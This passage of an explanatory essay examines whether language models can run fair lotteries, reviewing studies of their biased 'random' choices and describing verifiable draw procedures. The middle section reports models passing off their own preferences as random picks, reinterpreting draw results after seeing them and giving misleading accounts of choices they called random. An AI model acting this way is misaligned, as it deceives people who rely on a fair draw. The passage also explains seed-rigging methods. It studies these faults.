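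They also deny that the ordinary inconsistency of human decision-makers is random enough. Judges disagree with each other and with their own past decisions, but nothing ensures that this variation gives people chances in proportion to their claims, and prejudice can skew it. The same worry applies to machines. Cal has to trust that the draw gave him a 30 per cent chance, and he probably shouldn't trust a draw run by a language model.

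### Heads, seven and the first option on the list

In the blog post *All I Want for Christmas is a Random Number*, the software company Logic asked GPT-4o 200 times to pick one of four gifts at random, and the model chose the toy gun 3.5 per cent of the time. When Logic told it to pick a number from 1 to 4 first and take the matching gift, it chose the gun 60 per cent of the time.

Researchers have found the same thing in larger tests. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that large models asked for a random number were as biased as small ones, and that the bias varied with the language of the prompt. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. They asked each model for one number at a time, 1,000 times per distribution, and ran a standard statistical test on the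 results. Ten of the 11 models failed on all 15 distributions. The models did a little better when they wrote all 1,000 numbers in one answer, where they could take the earlier numbers into account, but the median model passed only 7 per cent of the tests.

With 1,000 numbers, such tests can detect fairly small errors, so a failure alone doesn't show that the bias matters. But in many cases the bias is large. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. Each model had one server that it almost never chose. An attacker who noticed this and attacked that server would succeed at least 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent against a fair draw.

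Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, got heads in 85 per cent of 200 coin flips. When they banned the value a model chose most often, it avoided that value but favoured another. To pick between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent, a model should give the first a score $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher than the second. They measured a gap of 6.5 without the probabilities in the prompt and 14.75 with them. A gap of 14.75 makes the first option about 2.5 million times as likely as the second. The model apparently treated "70 per cent" as a sign of which answer was right. Correcting this by temperature alone would require a setting of about 14.75 / 0.85 ≈ 17, and the software allowed at most 2.

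The later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant, may be largely responsible for this skew. Gu and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 3, a small open model, on choosing a digit from 0 to 9. The version with only the initial training chose no digit more than 14 per cent of the time, while the finished reasoning model chose one digit 69 per cent of the time. Settling on the best answer is usually useful in an assistant, but a fair draw requires every option to be equally likely.

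The biases vary with the language and the task, so a developer couldn't fix them all with a single correction. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models' coin tosses were nearly fair in one language and very unfair in another. Asked for a number between −10 and 10, most models favoured 3 and 7, positive or negative, yet most produced four-digit PINs almost evenly.

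### Following stated probabilities

A weighted lottery requires choosing between options with unequal probabilities. Foster (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Mix?* by telling six models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. The test used nine probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent, with 120 decisions per probability for the three commercial models and 480 for the three with downloadable weights. The table shows how much, on average, the models' choice frequencies differed from the stated probabilities when they reasoned before answering.

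| Model | Error without a generator (points) | Error with a generator (points) | Error expected from a perfect draw (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A program that always took the likelier letter would have an error of at least 15.4 points, so without a generator these models were hardly choosing at random. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini took the likelier letter in all 960 decisions. A fair draw would have picked the other letter about 166 times. If a model like this were told to run the job centre's lottery, it would probably give the place to Ben every time, while Cal believed he had a 30 per cent chance.

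When the models were shown their earlier choices, the totals looked right but the sequences did not look random. In all 48 sequences of ten decisions at 50 per cent, Gemma chose each letter exactly five times, so anyone who had seen the first nine choices could have predicted the tenth. A fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of the 48.

Averages can also hide a fixed rule, as Cullen and colleagues found in their first shutdown experiments. Foster ran a related game in which neither option was better. Gemma chose the first action listed in all 1,440 replies, but each action still got half the choices because Foster kept reversing the list.

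### A preference presented as chance

A bias in a model's random choices is more serious if it follows the model's preferences than if it is just a tendency to say "seven". In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they presented 10,000 pairs of these activities and asked the models to settle a debate between friends by picking one of the two completely at random. They measured the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

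For GPT-5.5 the correlation was 0.82. A coin-flip tool lowered it to 0.14. A tool that gave the exact time, whose last digits could serve as a random number, lowered it only to 0.53, although the model used the tool every time. The clock helped less because the model often decided what the number meant after seeing it. Claude Opus 4.7 did this too. It rated climbing a mountain at 73 and an expensive table at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run it got an even number and decided that even meant the mountain. In another, that rule would have picked the nightclub, but the model used a different rule and chose the mountain again.

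An agent that can choose its rule for reading a draw after seeing the result can always get the outcome it wants. In an even draw between two options, if it switches the rule in a share $s$ of the cases that go against it, its preferred option wins with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 s$. Switching in 40 per cent of those cases therefore makes that option win 70 per cent of the time. A coin toss makes this harder because heads conventionally means the first option.

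Nobody can detect the bias from one answer, because a fair draw would also have picked the mountain half the time. The models' explanations rarely helped either. Most described the pick as random or as an attempt to be random, sometimes when the model's own reasoning showed a deliberate choice. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a similar problem on questions about social groups, where bias matters more. The researchers collected answers that 12 models had described as a guess, a coin flip or impossible to determine. On one test of stereotypes, between 59 and 82 per cent of these answers were not random by the researchers' measure, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

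Betley and colleagues can't rule out that the models in the leisure results may have steered people towards what seemed good for them. Even then, the friends would have been misled, because they had asked for a random pick. The bias isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed none when they reasoned at the greatest length.

### What an external generator fixes

Foster's results suggest that most models can follow a lottery's rules if something else supplies the number. Gu and colleagues found the same when they put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt. For example, a model asked to pick one of seven colours using 0.639 multiplied it by seven to get 4.47, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, took the fifth colour.

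A model given a random number generator may not use it. In Foster's game, Gemma drew a random number in 98 per cent of decisions when the two actions were equally attractive, but in only 7 per cent when one offered a larger prize. A model could also keep drawing until it gets a particular result. Foster's tool allowed up to four draws per decision, which gives a 94 per cent chance of getting a chosen one of two equally likely results at least once. The models showed no sign of doing this, but they were choosing between letters and had nothing to gain.

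A safer tool would take a list of options and their probabilities, make one draw, record it and return the chosen option. The model would then have to set both the options and the probabilities before it could see the result. If the tool also carried out the chosen option, the model couldn't overrule the draw.

The generator can also fail. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to draw a number, separate runs kept producing the same result, probably because the system that ran the code started from the same seed each time. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed helped, but the weaker model followed this instruction less reliably, and runs at almost the same moment could still favour certain numbers.

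### Whoever holds the seed

A pseudo-random generator's output depends entirely on its seed, so a person who chooses the seed can choose the winner. Suppose an official wants a friend to win a lottery with 100 equal entrants. The official can run the program with one seed after another until the friend wins, then announce that seed. After 459 tries, which take a fraction of a second, the chance of having found such a seed is over 99 per cent. Publishing the code doesn't expose the fraud, because the announced draw uses the correct program and list, and anyone who repeats it with that seed will get the same winner. If someone else has fixed the seed, the official can get the same result by reordering the list.

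An official who can still add names or tell a friend which number to buy can rig a draw just by knowing the seed in advance. In 2015 an Iowa jury convicted an employee of the association that ran the American lottery game Hot Lotto. The employee had put software on the computer that drew the numbers and used it to obtain a winning ticket. Outsiders can sometimes work out a seed too. If a program uses the time in whole seconds as its seed, someone who knows the day has only 86,400 possibilities to check.

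Shared seeds cause a less obvious problem. If the five companies with one interview slot each all ran the vendor's lottery with the same seed and the same list, the same person would lose all five times, which is the exclusion the lottery was supposed to prevent.

### A draw that anyone can check

The blog Educated Guesswork lists what an organiser should publish before a draw: the names in a fixed order, the algorithm, and a way of getting the seed that people can verify, nobody can predict and no likely cheater controls. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, chooses which volunteers serve on its nominating committee using numbers such as lottery results or the last digits of share prices.

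That is enough for a single draw. Airport security has a harder problem, because it wants to search some passengers at random all day without letting anyone work out beforehand who they will be. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) gives a procedure for the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA):

1. Before the checkpoint opens, the TSA picks a secret random number R and publishes a commitment to it.
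2. Officials roll dice in public to get a second number, S.
3. The TSA adds R and S to get the day's key.
4. Each passenger gives a name, and a published formula uses the name and the key to decide whether to search that passenger.
5. At the end of the day the TSA reveals R, and anyone can check the commitment and every decision.

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The TSA joins R to a long random string and runs both through a function that produces a short code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to R, and the TSA can't find a different number and string that give the same code. The long string is needed because R may have few possible values, and an outsider could otherwise compute the code for each one and see which matched.

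Neither the TSA nor the passengers can control the key. Suppose both numbers run from 0 to 99 and the TSA keeps only the last two digits of their sum. If R is 37 and S, the number from the dice, is 85, the sum is 122 and the key is 22. Whatever R is, each value of S gives a different key, so fair dice make all 100 keys equally likely. The TSA must commit to R before it sees the dice, and the passengers see the dice but don't know R.

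The job centre could use the same key for its second place, with 00 to 59 for Ben, 60 to 89 for Cal and 90 to 99 for Dee. A key of 22 would give Ben the place, and Cal could check the arithmetic. Since the centre needs only one draw, it could leave out R and roll the dice in public, as long as it published the ranges first.

The procedure is weakest at the last step, because the TSA knows the key as soon as the dice have landed and can claim to have lost R if it has something to hide. The rules should state in advance what happens if it doesn't reveal R, for example that an outside body investigates every search made that day. An organiser can avoid holding a secret by using a public source of random numbers. Science News' *There's no cheating this random number generator* describes one that researchers designed to be tamper-proof, for uses such as jury selection and tax audits. People still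 have to trust whoever runs such a source, or combine several so that one honest source is enough.

Even when a complicated algorithm is used, people can watch the final draw. Organisers of citizens' assemblies use software to choose panels that match the population while giving volunteers chances as equal as possible, but onlookers can't easily follow how it works. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* proposes ending with a lottery in which every panel on a list has the same chance, so organisers can hold the draw in public. The job centre could hold a public draw by printing 100 tickets (60 for Ben, 30 for Cal and 10 for Dee) and having someone pull one from a drum.

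Checking the draw doesn't show whether each applicant was given the right chance of winning. If the ten models undervalued Cal's claim because of a fault in the data, Cal's chance would be too low even in an honest draw. To contest it, Cal would need to see how the centre arrived at 30 per cent, which may involve other applicants' private records. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can help, because it lets the centre prove that it applied the formula it had committed to, using the records it had committed to, without revealing either. People would still have to debate whether the formula was fair.
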